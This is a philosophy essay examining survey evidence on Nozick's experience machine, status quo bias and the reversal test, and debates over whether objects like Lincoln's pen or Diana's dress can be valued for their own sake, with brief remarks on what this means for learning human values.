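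There is good evidence that people favour what they already have in more ordinary choices. Weijers cites a 1991 study by Hartman, Doane and Woo of two groups of electricity customers. One group had a reliable, expensive supply, and the other had a cheaper supply that failed more often. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability, with their current one marked. About 60 per cent of each group preferred what they already had, and only 6 per cent wanted what the other group had. Weijers allows that there could be other explanations, for instance that people had arranged their homes around the supply they were used to.

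Weijers calls the preference for the status quo irrational. Fearing that a machine might break down would be sensible in real life, but Nozick's story rules this out, so anyone who still gives weight to that fear is making a mistake. This is a judgement about how people ought to choose, and the philosopher Jacob Nebel has argued that some preferences for the status quo are reasonable. A tester who wants to know what people value need not settle that dispute. If someone refuses S because X came first, and would have refused X if S had come first, the refusal does not reveal any feature of X that they want for its own sake.

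### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, developed a general method for detecting status quo bias in judgements about any quantity that could go up or down. The method is to ask people who think that raising the quantity would make things worse overall whether lowering it would make things better. If they think that would be worse too, they need to explain why the present level cannot be improved on. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they favour that level simply because it is the present one.

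A quantity of this kind can take many values, but only a few can be local optima (points from which a small step in either direction makes things worse). It would be surprising if the current value were one of those few by chance. Bostrom and Ord add that people can often meet the challenge, so not wanting change in either direction does not prove bias. *Reversal test*, an entry on the website LessWrong, gives the example of lifespan. Someone who opposes longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons to think that the current length is best.

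Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Suppose a safe and affordable genetic technique could increase it, and a critic objects that cleverer people would build more dangerous weapons. By the same reasoning, slightly duller people would build less dangerous ones, so the critic should favour making people duller. Most critics would not, so they have to explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one. They might answer that society has adapted to it and that any change would be disruptive.

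The double reversal test is meant to address answers of this sort. In the test's scenario, a pollutant is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use the genetic technique to cancel out its effect. Years later the pollutant disappears, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless people undo the treatment. A critic who would not undo it prefers the higher level when it would come about by default, which suggests that the technique would have been worth using even without the pollutant. The critic can still reply that using it then would have had drawbacks, such as disruption, that the scenario avoids.

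Weijers says that the Trip to Reality amounts to a reversal test of the experience machine, but the two are less alike than this suggests. Bostrom and Ord reverse the direction of a change, while Kolber and Weijers reverse the starting point. The argument from coincidence also needs a quantity that could go up or down, and a person who lives entirely in reality can't have more contact with it. If more contact with reality is always better, that person already has the best amount, and this is no coincidence. The suspicion of bias therefore has to rest on how people answer when they start in the machine. In this respect the stories are closer to the double reversal test, which also asks people whether they would undo a change that has already happened.

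### Choosing for a stranger

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the story makes the machine the status quo, so any bias that used to favour reality now favours the machine. Comparing the two versions can show that the starting point matters, but neither version gives an undistorted answer. Weijers had already made the same point about De Brigard's stories and tried to write one in which neither option was the status quo.

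On 15 August 2012, Weijers handed out surveys in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student responded to only one of seven stories. Three of the stories depart step by step from Nozick's.

In the story about oneself, respondents still decide whether to enter a machine, but the wording is meant to exclude irrelevant worries. They are asked to imagine that they have been in a machine before, without knowing at the time that it was producing their experiences. They remember an unpredictable series of remarkable experiences, far more enjoyable and varied than ordinary life. They are also told to assume that the machines always work and to ignore how their choice would affect other people.

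In the next story, a stranger called Boris gets the same offer, and the respondent says what Boris should do. The idea is that people are less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own, and may think about it more clearly.

The last story also removes Boris's status quo. Boris has just discovered that someone has been secretly switching him between reality and a machine, and that he has spent half his life in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones were in reality. He must now choose one for good. Whichever he chooses, he will forget the choice and believe that he is in reality.

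Of the 77 students who read this last story, 42 (54.5 per cent) thought that Boris should choose the machine. Only 16 per cent had chosen it in Nozick's version. The shift is large, but a sample of 77 is too small to show that a majority of such students favour the machine. Weijers concludes only that the new story provides no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

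It is harder to say how much of the shift is due to the status quo. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, slides from a later talk, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 percentage points to the clearer wording, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to the half-and-half history. These figures are labelled "2011/2014" and seem to fit an earlier run of the experiment better than the published one. In that run, which Weijers carried out in 2011 at Victoria University of Wellington, 75 of 124 people (60 per cent) chose the machine for the half-and-half Boris, and 45 of 93 (48 per cent) chose it for the ordinary Boris. The 2011 stories also said that people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, whereas the 2012 stories said only that it felt that way.

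Weijers calculates that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two Borises, in the predicted direction, about one time in twenty. So the step designed to remove the status quo had a fairly small effect, with only borderline statistical support. This effect may also have another cause. Besides removing Boris's starting point, the half-and-half story says that his best experiences came from the machine and his worst from reality, which would be a reason to choose the machine whatever he was used to. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself may also reduce status quo bias, but it could make people more willing to accept risks they would not take themselves.

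Weijers also changes Nozick's question from whether you would plug in to what is "the best thing for Boris to do for himself". The new question suits a test of theories of well-being but is less suited to finding out what people want. A parent might think the machine would be best for their own well-being and still refuse it, because they want their children's lives to go well and want to have a part in that.

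About 45 per cent of the students chose reality for a stranger whose life there had been worse, and who had no status quo to protect. Attachment to the status quo does not naturally explain their answers. It also does not easily explain why more than 90 per cent chose the real life when Rowland made Boris's two possible lives equally happy.

### The people one would leave behind

Smith (2011), in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?*, argues that De Brigard's studies are faulty, partly because a person who leaves the machine in De Brigard's story loses all the friends and relatives they have ever known. Nozick's machine can at least give its users the experience of being with people they love, but De Brigard's students had no assurance that reality would offer this. They may have chosen to stay in the machine out of loyalty to particular people rather than a general reluctance to change.

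Smith tested two versions of the reversed story. In one, those who leave have to start a new life in reality and form new relationships. In the other, someone recreates all their acquaintances, so life goes on exactly as before. When leaving meant starting again, 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's most similar version. Smith's respondents came from two countries and were not all students, so De Brigard's result is less likely to be peculiar to undergraduates. Smith's later article, *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* (2012), mentions nine tests in three countries with "the opposite results" to De Brigard's, presumably counting the versions in which life went on as before.

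Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may make status quo bias look considerably stronger than it is, but thinks that a real effect remains. In the slides from a talk, Weijers also objects to the version in which everyone is recreated. If both lives feel the same, choosing reality doesn't make the experience any worse, so even someone who is nearly certain that only experience matters has a reason to choose reality in case it matters too. This objection is fair if the aim is to refute a theory of well-being. It matters less if the aim is to learn what people value, because someone who chooses reality when the experience is the same probably gives reality some weight, though perhaps very little.

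Smith thinks no one should rely on these surveys, including Smith's own. A student with a questionnaire feels none of the confusion, fear and disbelief of a person who has really just learned that their life is a simulation. The student is also likely to answer as the person they would like to be. Weijers replied in *We Can Test the Experience Machine* (2012) that the student's calm is an advantage, because De Brigard and Nozick want to know what people think they should choose, and people judge that better when they are calm. Smith answers that Weijers has given no reason to think that calm answers reveal what really moves people. For a tester looking for someone's ends, a calm answer is better evidence of what the person would endorse on reflection, but it may be a poor prediction of what they would do if they really faced the choice.

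Weijers later tested the importance of relationships directly, in an online survey of American adults. The first version offered 140 people a permanent place in a personal machine, where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but nobody real. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42 per cent said they should accept. A second version, given to 101 other people, added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. The respondents would have no further contact with them whether they accepted or not. This time 68 per cent said they should accept.

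So refusals fell from 58 per cent to 32 per cent when staying in reality no longer meant staying with the people one knows. Weijers takes this to show that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. If that is right, many refusals express an end, the company of certain real people, that is more specific than Nozick's "contact with reality". In the abstract for the talk, Weijers notes Smith's view that choosing on this basis may be rational.

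However, the second version of the survey also tells respondents that everyone they trust has chosen the machine, which is a strong recommendation. It removes much of their status quo too, since life without any of their family or friends would be very different from the life they had. Attachment to the status quo would therefore predict the same fall in refusals as attachment to people. Separating the two would require a story that changed everything familiar except the people, or one that replaced only the people.

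Respondents to the first version of the survey began in reality, as Nozick's do, but only 58 per cent refused, compared with 84 per cent of students given Nozick's own wording. The groups and the questions differed, but clearer instructions may account for part of what others have attributed to the status quo. Individual circumstances also seem to matter. People who had felt more depressed in the past week, or who were more interested in virtual reality, were less likely to stay out of the machine. Weijers warns that these results come from searching through many variables without correcting for their number.

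De Brigard (2025) still defends the original interpretation in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, arguing that status quo bias and risk aversion may both influence people's reluctance to plug in, and that the reversed story supports this. The chapter also draws a parallel with Second Life, a virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. This is good evidence that people can care about what happens in a simulated place. But these users know where they are, can log off when they like, and spend much of their time there with other real people, so they have not given up what Nozick's machine would take from them.

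## The view that refusal shows people value reality itself

A little over half the students who read Weijers's half-and-half story thought that Boris should choose the machine, which had given him nearly all his best experiences. Rowland replies that these students may still think reality matters for its own sake, but that so much extra happiness matters more. To find out whether reality matters to people at all, a tester should offer a machine life that is exactly as happy as the real one.

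### Weighing reality against pleasure

Simple weights show how the same person can accept one machine and refuse another. Suppose Nadia scores a life by its enjoyment and adds 6 points if the life is real. A real life with 10 points of enjoyment then scores 16. She would accept a machine that offers 20 points of enjoyment, but refuse one that offers 10 or even 15. When she accepts the 20-point machine, a tester learns that reality is worth less than 10 points to her, but she may still value it a good deal.

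Rowland calls the corresponding theory of well-being "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism". It holds that living in reality is good for us in itself, but that a very pleasant life outside reality is better for us than a far less pleasant life in it. Rowland thinks De Brigard's surveys show that many people hold this view, because far more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. But this gap is good evidence only that people value pleasure. It is no evidence that they value reality, because anyone who cares about pleasure, even someone who cares about nothing else, is more likely to stay when the alternative is prison.

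Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, applies the idea of weighing more widely. On this account, people who respond to a machine story are working out gains and trade-offs, and their answers do not directly express what they think is valuable. That could explain why answers differ so much from story to story, since each story changes what there is to gain and lose. But freely chosen weights can fit almost any set of answers, so a tester has to hold enjoyment fixed to learn anything about the weight people give to reality.

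### Two lives that feel the same

Roger Crisp, in a 2006 article that Buscicchi (2021) discusses at length in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. The first is rich and pleasant, and includes writing a great novel, making important scientific discoveries and showing courage, wit and love. The second takes place in an experience machine. A hedonist about well-being has to say that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, and Crisp expects most of us to recoil from that.

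*How to Use the Experience Machine* (Lin, 2015) makes the comparison stricter. Adam lives a good life of the kind available in Western countries. Bill has the same experiences in the same order, but in a machine. His mother, the only person who knew she was pregnant, died in childbirth, and a robot connected him immediately afterwards. Nobody else has ever known that Bill exists, so nobody misses him or depends on him. If Adam's life is still better for Adam than Bill's is for Bill, hedonism is false.

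Lin deliberately avoids asking whether anyone would plug in. Neither Adam nor Bill ever switches, so readers don't have to consider giving up the status quo, abandoning relatives or climbing into a tank. Lin relies only on the judgement that one life is better than the other, and makes no claim about what people want. The two may differ, as they may when Weijers asks what is best for Boris, though Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, treat choosing a life, preferring it and judging it better as equivalent in most cases.

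Shelly Kagan made a similar comparison in 1994 that didn't involve a machine. A businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his firm is doing well. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, the neighbours wanted his charitable donations and his partner was embezzling money. Kagan compares him with a man who felt exactly the same but whose beliefs were true. Nozick had described a very similar life in 1989, and doubted that anyone would wish it on their children. In Nozick's view, the deceived man enjoys believing that his family loves him because he wants their love, so the pleasure depends on an end outside his experience.

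Buscicchi doubts that readers can judge the businessman's life by itself, because they dislike the people who exploit him, may think him a bit dim for not noticing, and find it hard to believe he never found out. Bill's story has no villains but is much more outlandish. The two stories have different faults and seem to prompt the same judgement, so neither story's faults are likely to explain that judgement.

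### Seventy-three out of eighty-one

Rowland asked 81 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to compare life in a machine and life in reality on equal terms. Boris has again spent half his life in each, but this time half of his most enjoyable experiences come from each. He must choose one permanently, and will not go on living if he refuses. He knows he will be just as happy either way. The machine is safe and will not break down, both lives are equally long, and he will forget having chosen. Respondents had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family, friends and society.

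Seventy-three respondents (90 per cent) said that Boris should choose the real life, and eight said he should choose the machine. Seven of those eight wrote explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box, or that they thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. At most one person in 81 understood the offer and still preferred the machine. Sampling error is too small to change this result, since a survey of this size would put the true share for reality between about 82 and 95 per cent.

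The form had no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a convinced hedonist would want to give. Buscicchi calls this a damaging flaw. Rowland replies by citing the written explanations, in which only one of the 73 said they would have ticked such a box and most said that reality matters in itself. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. If 20 respondents had been indifferent, about ten of them should have ticked the machine for no particular reason, but nothing close to that number did.

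Rowland's answer is fairly convincing, although people can invent explanations afterwards to justify a choice, as Weijers and Nicholls point out. Stevenson observes that De Brigard's and Weijers's surveys also offered only two options, and would have liked respondents to be able to answer "don't know". If the lack of that option discredits Rowland's result, it also casts doubt on the results Rowland was replying to.

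### A good that costs nothing

Expecting an even split assumes that someone who cares only about experience has no reason to prefer reality. Weijers had already questioned this assumption when Smith offered people a reality with all their acquaintances recreated. Suppose Omar is nearly sure that only enjoyment matters, but allows a small chance that reality matters too. In Rowland's story, Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so Omar should recommend it, just as he would tell a friend to accept a free lottery ticket. Weijers and Nicholls call this the "freebie problem". Weijers's *The freebie problem* (2018) contrasts Nozick's machine, where people must give up bliss to choose reality, with Kagan's businessman, where they give up nothing.

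If comparisons like Kagan's refuted hedonism, they would refute every theory of well-being. One theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Even a supporter of this theory should prefer a joyful life to a joyless one in which equally many desires come true. Other philosophers list several goods, such as knowledge, play and friendship. Buscicchi points out that one could always add another item that might be good, and people would prefer the life that included it. By this reasoning, everything that anyone half suspects of being good would be good. G. E. Moore's comparison between a beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone will ever see, has the same structure.

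Nozick addressed this difficulty in 1989 while discussing a different preference. Most people would rather have a life in which happiness rises than one in which it falls, even if the total is the same. Nozick added that people would give up some happiness to get the rising life, and concluded that the direction matters "beyond breaking ties". Rowland's survey shows that people favor reality when it is a tie-breaker, but not what they would give up for it.

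A small loss of enjoyment would be enough to tell Omar from Nadia. Suppose Omar is 95 per cent sure that reality is worth nothing and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is worth 6 points. Its expected value to him is then 0.3 points. If the real life offers 10 points of enjoyment, the two choose as follows.

| Enjoyment in the machine | Omar, who credits reality with 0.3 | Nadia, who credits reality with 6 |
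|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reality | Reality |
| 11 | Machine | Reality |
| 15 | Machine | Reality |
| 20 | Machine | Machine |

Neither Rowland's equal offer nor one as generous as 20 can separate them, but a machine that offers slightly more happiness than reality can. Weijers and Nicholls would instead ask readers to rate two lives from 1 to 10, one spent entirely in a machine with very pleasant experiences and the other lived in reality with slightly pleasant ones. Ratings let people express a tie without choosing an option that invites a noncommittal answer. But with so large a difference in pleasure, Rowland's original complaint applies again, because Nadia might also rate the machine life higher. Weijers and Nicholls do not settle how large the difference should be, and say that it depends on how confident a reasonable person can be in a theory of well-being.

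Omar's 0.3 points come from his doubts about hedonism. Most people who answer surveys on Mechanical Turk probably have no theory of well-being to hedge against, and Rowland's respondents mostly wrote that reality matters, not just that it might. So hedging probably explains few of their answers, though the 90 per cent figure doesn't measure how much they value reality.

### The good one could do in the real world

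Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer another explanation of why people prefer the real life in these comparisons. Unlike a person in a machine, a person living in the world can contribute to it. Readers may therefore think Adam's life is morally better than Bill's, and mistake this for a judgement that it is better for Adam. Buscicchi finds this plausible, and illustrates it with a pair of lives from another paper. In one, Becky is a scientist whose research will reveal the cure for cancer. In the other, she has the same experiences in a machine, and her work cures nobody. Few readers could compare the two lives without thinking of the patients her research would cure.

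Lin rejects the suggestion as unreasonable. The story of Adam and Bill partly guards against it, since nobody needs Bill outside the machine, but an ordinary good life like Adam's would still help other people in ways that Bill's cannot. Rowland told respondents to disregard everyone except Boris, but some may not have done so, just as some participants in earlier surveys mentioned their families despite instructions to ignore them.

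A study of what people value does not need to filter out moral concern, since that is one of the things they value. Someone who wants a real life so that they can actually help others has a goal that the experience machine does not serve. Reality might then matter to them only as a condition of helping. Nozick's result machine, which produces in the world whatever a person would have produced themselves, would test this. If someone would enter the experience machine once the result machine had taken over their good works, they wanted reality for its effects.

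### A pill instead of a tank

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less artificial and less disruptive substitutes. In one scenario, people could take a daily pill for the rest of their lives that would make their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable, with no harmful long-term effects. The machine was accepted by 29 per cent and the pill by 53 per cent. A machine that prevented unpleasant experiences, rather than supplying pleasant ones, had a similar acceptance rate of 26 per cent, so how the benefit was delivered seems to have mattered much more than the kind of benefit.

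This could support the view that people value reality. Someone on the pill still lives in the world, sees what is there and talks to real people. If people refuse the machine because they would lose those things, more of them should accept the pill, and more did. But people also know what taking a pill is like, whereas a machine that takes over one's whole experience is strange and perhaps frightening. Either difference could explain the higher acceptance.

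Buscicchi concludes that the pill and the machine test different things and should not be compared. The pill alters how people feel about events without altering how they perceive them, as amphetamines or cocaine might. The choice is then between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation. A person on the pill might feel cheerful at a friend's funeral. If people value fitting feelings as an end, that would explain why 47 per cent refused a substitute that left their contact with the world intact. It would also fit Nozick's 1989 remark that people want certain important emotions to be fitting and based on facts. To test for this end separately, Buscicchi suggests offering two virtual lives with the same storyline, one with feelings that suit the events and the other with extra pleasure throughout.

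A substitute can preserve contact with reality and still leave out something that nearly half of people may care about. This is useful to know when trying to find out what people want, though the new question the pill raises may be a nuisance for someone interested in theories of well-being.

### What people may mean by reality

"Contact with reality" is a loose description, because experience machines can differ in what they cut people off from. The user may be the only conscious being in the simulated world or may share it with real people. Nozick imagined a machine that gives everyone matching parts of the same illusion. He found it less objectionable than a solitary machine but still objectionable, because people want to share a world and want that world to be actual.

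Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, is more favourable to a shared machine, in which people make choices, form relationships and achieve things. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro takes the same planning, skill and decisions as climbing the real one, and Crisp comes to doubt that it matters to our well-being which one we climb. He adds that younger people may already care less about the distinction, citing a friend who invests in digital tokens of artworks. One investor's remark is weak evidence about a generation. But someone who turned down Nozick's tank and then entered Crisp's shared world would have shown that they wanted company and achievement, and did not need the mountain to be real.

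Users may also be more or less mistaken about the simulated world itself. A birdwatcher in a machine might keep a record of the birds in a simulated wood. If the program tracks each bird even when no one is looking, the record may be accurate, and the birdwatcher has discovered something. But if the program produces a bird whenever the birdwatcher raises the binoculars, there was nothing to discover. A person could object strongly to the second wood and hardly at all to the first, although neither contains a living bird.

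The birdwatcher may know about the world outside the machine and visit the wood at weekends, or may believe that the wood is all there is. A tester could therefore also offer a machine whose users know the truth about it, which would satisfy anyone who minds only the false belief. Nozick mentions other forms of contact with reality that people want, including exploring it, changing it and making choices that are actually free.

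Rowland's survey does not distinguish between these ends. In the story, a person in the machine feels that their relationships and achievements are real, but they do not really do the things they seem to do. The story leaves open whether anyone else is in the machine with Boris. The 73 people who chose the real life for him may have wanted him to have real friends, to do things himself or not to live under an illusion, and they may not all have wanted the same thing.

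### What people value and what is valuable

The usual argument against hedonism is an inference from what matters to people to what is good for them. That inference can fail even if neither bias nor the freebie problem has distorted anyone's answers.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein argues that the desire for pleasure explains how we form all our other desires. People may have come to want contact with reality because those who lose it usually suffer, which would explain the desire without assuming that reality is good in itself. Lin replies that this account of how our desires arose would not support hedonism even if it were true. Whoever is right, a person who now wants contact with reality for its own sake has it as an end, whatever the desire's origin.

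An AI system trying to learn what people value can leave that dispute open, but settling it could change how the system treats them. An assistant that took reality to be good for everyone would have a reason to steer everyone away from the machine, including someone who had thought it over and cared only about how life feels. An assistant guided only by what people value would have no such reason in that person's case. It would have to learn what each person values, and Rowland's figures would support only a first guess, since they record what 81 strangers thought best for Boris, not what they wanted for themselves.

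## The view that things can be valued for their own sake because of their history

Rowland's respondents preferred one of two lives that felt exactly the same to the person living them. People make similar choices between objects. Someone may want an artist's original painting rather than a copy that no expert could tell apart from it. One explanation is that people value the original for its own sake because of who made it, which would make its value final but extrinsic. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can have this kind of value, and much of the disagreement goes back to the isolation test, which G. E. Moore proposed in 1903.

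### A thing by itself

Moore describes the test in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He asks which things would still seem good if they existed alone, and compares them in isolation to find out how much intrinsic value each has. Moore thinks this stops us from mistaking what we cannot do without for what is good in itself. For instance, he believes that perhaps nothing very good can exist in this world without freedom, but that freedom has no value of its own. A world that contained only such necessities would be worthless. Moore thinks by far the best things are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects.

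Imagining a thing in isolation exposes things that are valuable only as means, because it removes everything they could lead to. But it also removes a thing's history. A universe containing only the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation would have no Lincoln and no slaves to free, so any value the pen has because of its past would be lost before anyone judged it.

Moore would not have seen this as a fault, because he held that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own nature, so "anything exactly like it" must have that value to the same degree. If all final value were of this kind, a perfect copy would always be as good as the original. Offering someone a perfect copy is like running a controlled experiment, since the copy differs from the original only in its relations to other things. If a person believes that the copy is perfect and still insists on the original,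 one of those relations matters to them.

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley noticed that such value is odd from Moore's point of view. The Post Office could take away a rare stamp's value "without altering the stamp at all" by printing a few hundred million more. Beardsley thought this meant that the stamp was not valuable for its own sake, even though it need not be valuable for the sake of anything else. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that valuing something for its own sake has to depend on what the thing is like in itself.

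### The pen, the dress and the valley

Lincoln's pen, from Kagan's *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998), is the best-known example of extrinsic final value. Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation with it in 1863, and it is no longer needed for that purpose. In a passage that Tucker quotes, Kagan tentatively suggests that its continued existence nevertheless has value as an end and that "the world is richer for the existence of the pen". The pen would then have final value because it was once a means. If that is possible, Kagan concludes, philosophers have been wrong to treat intrinsic and instrumental value as opposites.

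Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add one of Princess Diana's dresses, Napoleon's hat, a gun used at Verdun, and an original work of art, which people may value because the artist made it. Each matters because of its connection with a notable person or event. Rarity can add to this value. If many of Napoleon's hats had survived, we might value each one much less.

A wilderness is the most useful example for later sections. *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value* (O'Neill, 1992) discusses an argument that rarity should have no place in environmental ethics. According to this argument, an environmental ethic gives natural things intrinsic value, but a thing's rarity depends on how many others there are, so the value of being rare cannot be intrinsic and has no place in such an ethic. O'Neill points out that "intrinsic" means "not merely as a means" in the claim about natural things, but "depending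 on nothing outside the thing" in the claim about rarity.

Something can be valued for its relation to human beings without being valued for its usefulness to them. John Muir opposed damming the Hetch Hetchy valley in California on the grounds that wild mountain parks should lack all "marks of man's work". The absence of such marks is a relation to people, because it depends on their having stayed away, but it isn't a service to them. If engineers later drained the reservoir and replanted the valley tree for tree, someone who shared Muir's view could admire the result and still say that the wild valley was gone.

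### What value rests on and what makes it a value

Korsgaard had already argued that final value need not be intrinsic, but for a reason that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject. In Korsgaard's view, a thing can be good as an end because somebody takes an interest in it. Its goodness then comes from that person's interest, which lies outside the thing, so the goodness is extrinsic.

The word "source" is ambiguous. It can mean the properties for which someone values the object, which philosophers call the supervenience base of its value, or whatever makes those properties count as valuable, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call the constitutive grounds. They compare this with chess. A particular move is legal because of what kind of move it is and where the pieces stand. Moves of that kind are legal because of the game's conventions, which aren't visible on the board.

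Suppose that value does come from human desires, and that Ines keeps two pebbles on her desk. She loves one for its colour and smoothness, and the other because it comes from the beach where she learned to swim. Her desire lies outside both pebbles, so by Korsgaard's argument the value of both is extrinsic. But everything she loves about the smooth pebble is in the pebble itself, so she should be content with a perfect copy. A copy of the other pebble would lack what she loves about it, because it would not come from the beach. By offering copies, a tester can learn which properties Ines's valuing rests on, but not whether all value comes from desire.

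Ines's reasons for keeping the second pebble also refer to its properties. If asked why she won't throw it away, she would mention the beach. She would not normally say "because I want it", although her wanting it may be what gives the pebble its value.

O'Neill finds a similar confusion in environmental ethics, between the source of value and its object. Even someone who thinks that value judgements only express the speaker's attitudes can want rain forests to exist after humans have died out, and the object of that attitude is the forests, not human beings. Anyone who tries to learn values from behaviour risks the same confusion, because all the evidence will consist of human preferences. It would be a mistake to infer from this that people want only their own satisfaction.

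The criticism does not undermine Korsgaard's other example, the mink coat that people value for its own sake on condition that it is useful. Usefulness is a relation, and in this case it is one of the properties that give the coat its value.

### Whether the dress is only a means

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider the objection that Diana's admirers may want her dress as a means to a connection with her. They answer that a wish for connection may help to cause someone's attitude to the dress without making that attitude instrumental. People who idolise Diana, they say, do not "simply find the dress useful for some purpose".

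For the dress, this is little more than a denial. Their comparison with O'Neill's wilderness is stronger. They point out that the wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never visit it. Similarly, an admirer of Diana might leave money in a will for the care of a dress in a vault that nobody may enter. After death, the admirer will get no sense of connection from the dress. A sceptic can reply that the admirer enjoys the thought of its survival now. But, as with Nozick's deceived man, that thought would hardly please somebody who did not already want the dress to survive.

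### Things and states of affairs

Michael Zimmerman and several other philosophers hold that a dress is the wrong sort of thing to have final value. If anything has final value in this case, they think, it is a state of affairs, such as there being a dress that belonged to Diana. Her ownership is external to the dress but part of this state, so the state's value depends only on what the state contains. Moore could then still hold that all final value is intrinsic. His isolation test would also still work, as long as one isolated the whole state and not just the dress.

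This view has some attractions. Values are easier to add up if they all belong to the same kind of thing, and preferences do seem to be about states. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple. Tucker's *From an Axiological Standpoint* gives two more arguments for the view. First, an end is a goal, and only a state of affairs can be a goal. I can aim to listen to Lucy or to learn from her, but I cannot aim at Lucy. Second, if Charlie is valuable because he is kind, and his being kind is valuable too, then we have counted his kindness twice. We have to choose between Charlie and his being kind, and Tucker chooses the state because it already contains everything needed to explain its value. Tucker allows that the second argument may not be decisive.

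Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that a dress cannot be an end in the sense of a goal, so they prefer the phrase "for its own sake". But they think the reduction to states reverses the order of explanation. If it is good that the wilderness exists, this is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that wanting or promoting is the only proper response to value. People cherish a dress, protect a valley and love a person, and they direct these attitudes at the thing itself. They quote Elizabeth Anderson's observation that someone who loves a gravely ill person may wish that person a quick death. In that case, the love doesn't include a wish that the person go on existing.

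They also ask which state is supposed to be valuable. It might be that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that it has been made. Or perhaps no state is good, but deliberately destroying the dress would be bad.

For a tester, whether people value things or states matters less than which state they value. Both sides of that dispute predict that an admirer will refuse a copy, because a copy is not the dress and its existence does not mean that a dress of Diana's exists. Yudkowsky's utility function U, which assigns numbers to outcomes, already treats values as Zimmerman does and can represent the refusal, but it could assign the value to the wrong state. Two admirers might both refuse the copy for different reasons. One who wants the dress to last will pay for mothballs as well as a guard, whereas one who objects only to deliberate destruction will pay only for the guard.

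### Tucker's argument and the word "because"

Tucker's main objection, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, is that these things fail to have final value by the standards of the very people who use them as examples. Tucker finds three accounts of final value in their work. On the first, a thing has final value only if its value is non-derivative, which means that it is not valuable because something else is. On the second, it must be fitting to care about the thing for its own sake, and not because it is fitting to care about something else. On the third, the thing must contribute directly to the value of the world, and not because something else contributes. Applied to Lincoln's pen, the argument from the first account has three steps:

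1. If the pen has final value, this is because it has instrumental value.
2. If it has instrumental value, this is because something else has value, in this case the freeing of the slaves.
3. So if the pen has final value, this is because something else has value.

But on the first account, a thing's final value cannot depend on the value of something else, so the pen has none. Similar arguments rule out final value for the pen on the other two accounts, and for the mink coat as well. Diana's dress is slightly different, since nobody claims that it matters because it was useful. Tucker argues that its value must still depend on the value of Diana's life and actions, because the dress would have a different value if she had been a villain.

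The third step depends on "because" being transitive, meaning that if A is so because of B, and B because of C, then A is so because of C. Causation often isn't transitive. A hiker ducks because a boulder is falling, and survives because she ducked, but the falling boulder is not why she survives. Tucker, however, uses "because" in a non-causal sense, for what explains a thing's value, wholly or in part, and explanations of this sort may well be transitive more reliably.

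A more serious problem is that the two premises give different kinds of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between value that a thing derives from the value of something else and value that rests on certain features of the thing. Even non-derivative value rests on features. A pleasant experience, for example, may be good in its own right and also good because it is pleasant. The first premise identifies the feature on which the pen's final value rests, which is its part in history. The second explains how that part in history came to be instrumentally valuable. Together they show that the value of emancipation is part of the full explanation of why the pen matters, but not that the pen's value is merely derived from the value of emancipation, as a bus ticket's value is derived from the value of the journey.

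Tucker's argument would also have an implausible implication about admiration. Suppose we admire a woman because she pulled two children out of a river. The rescue matters because the children matter, so our admiration is fitting only because it is fitting to care about the children. By Tucker's reasoning, we therefore cannot admire her for her own sake. But most people would say that they admire the woman herself because of the rescue.

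Tucker anticipates a simpler reply, that a thing's value is derivative only if it depends entirely on the value of other things. Tucker answers that a knife's usefulness would then be non-derivative too, because it depends on the shape of the blade as well as on the value of what the knife can do. That is a fair objection to this wording, but the knife and the pen also differ in what we lose by replacing them. According to the encyclopedia, the world loses no value when someone finds a shorter route to the end of a chain of means. So if a machine slices the bread instead, nothing of value is lost with the knife. But Kagan would think that something had been lost if the pen burned, even though the slaves would be no less free.

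*Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), a blog post about Tucker's article, recommends changing the second account so that final value depends on the kind of care a thing deserves, whatever explains why it deserves it. If it is fitting to want the pen to survive, and not merely as a means, then the pen has final value, even if the explanation involves Lincoln and emancipation. A reader objected in the comments that we can also want something as a sign. A patient hopes for an X-ray that shows no broken bone, though the picture is neither a means to a sound bone nor an end, and the reader asked why the pen is any different. The blogger answered that any equally informative sign could replace the X-ray, while historical artefacts are not so replaceable.

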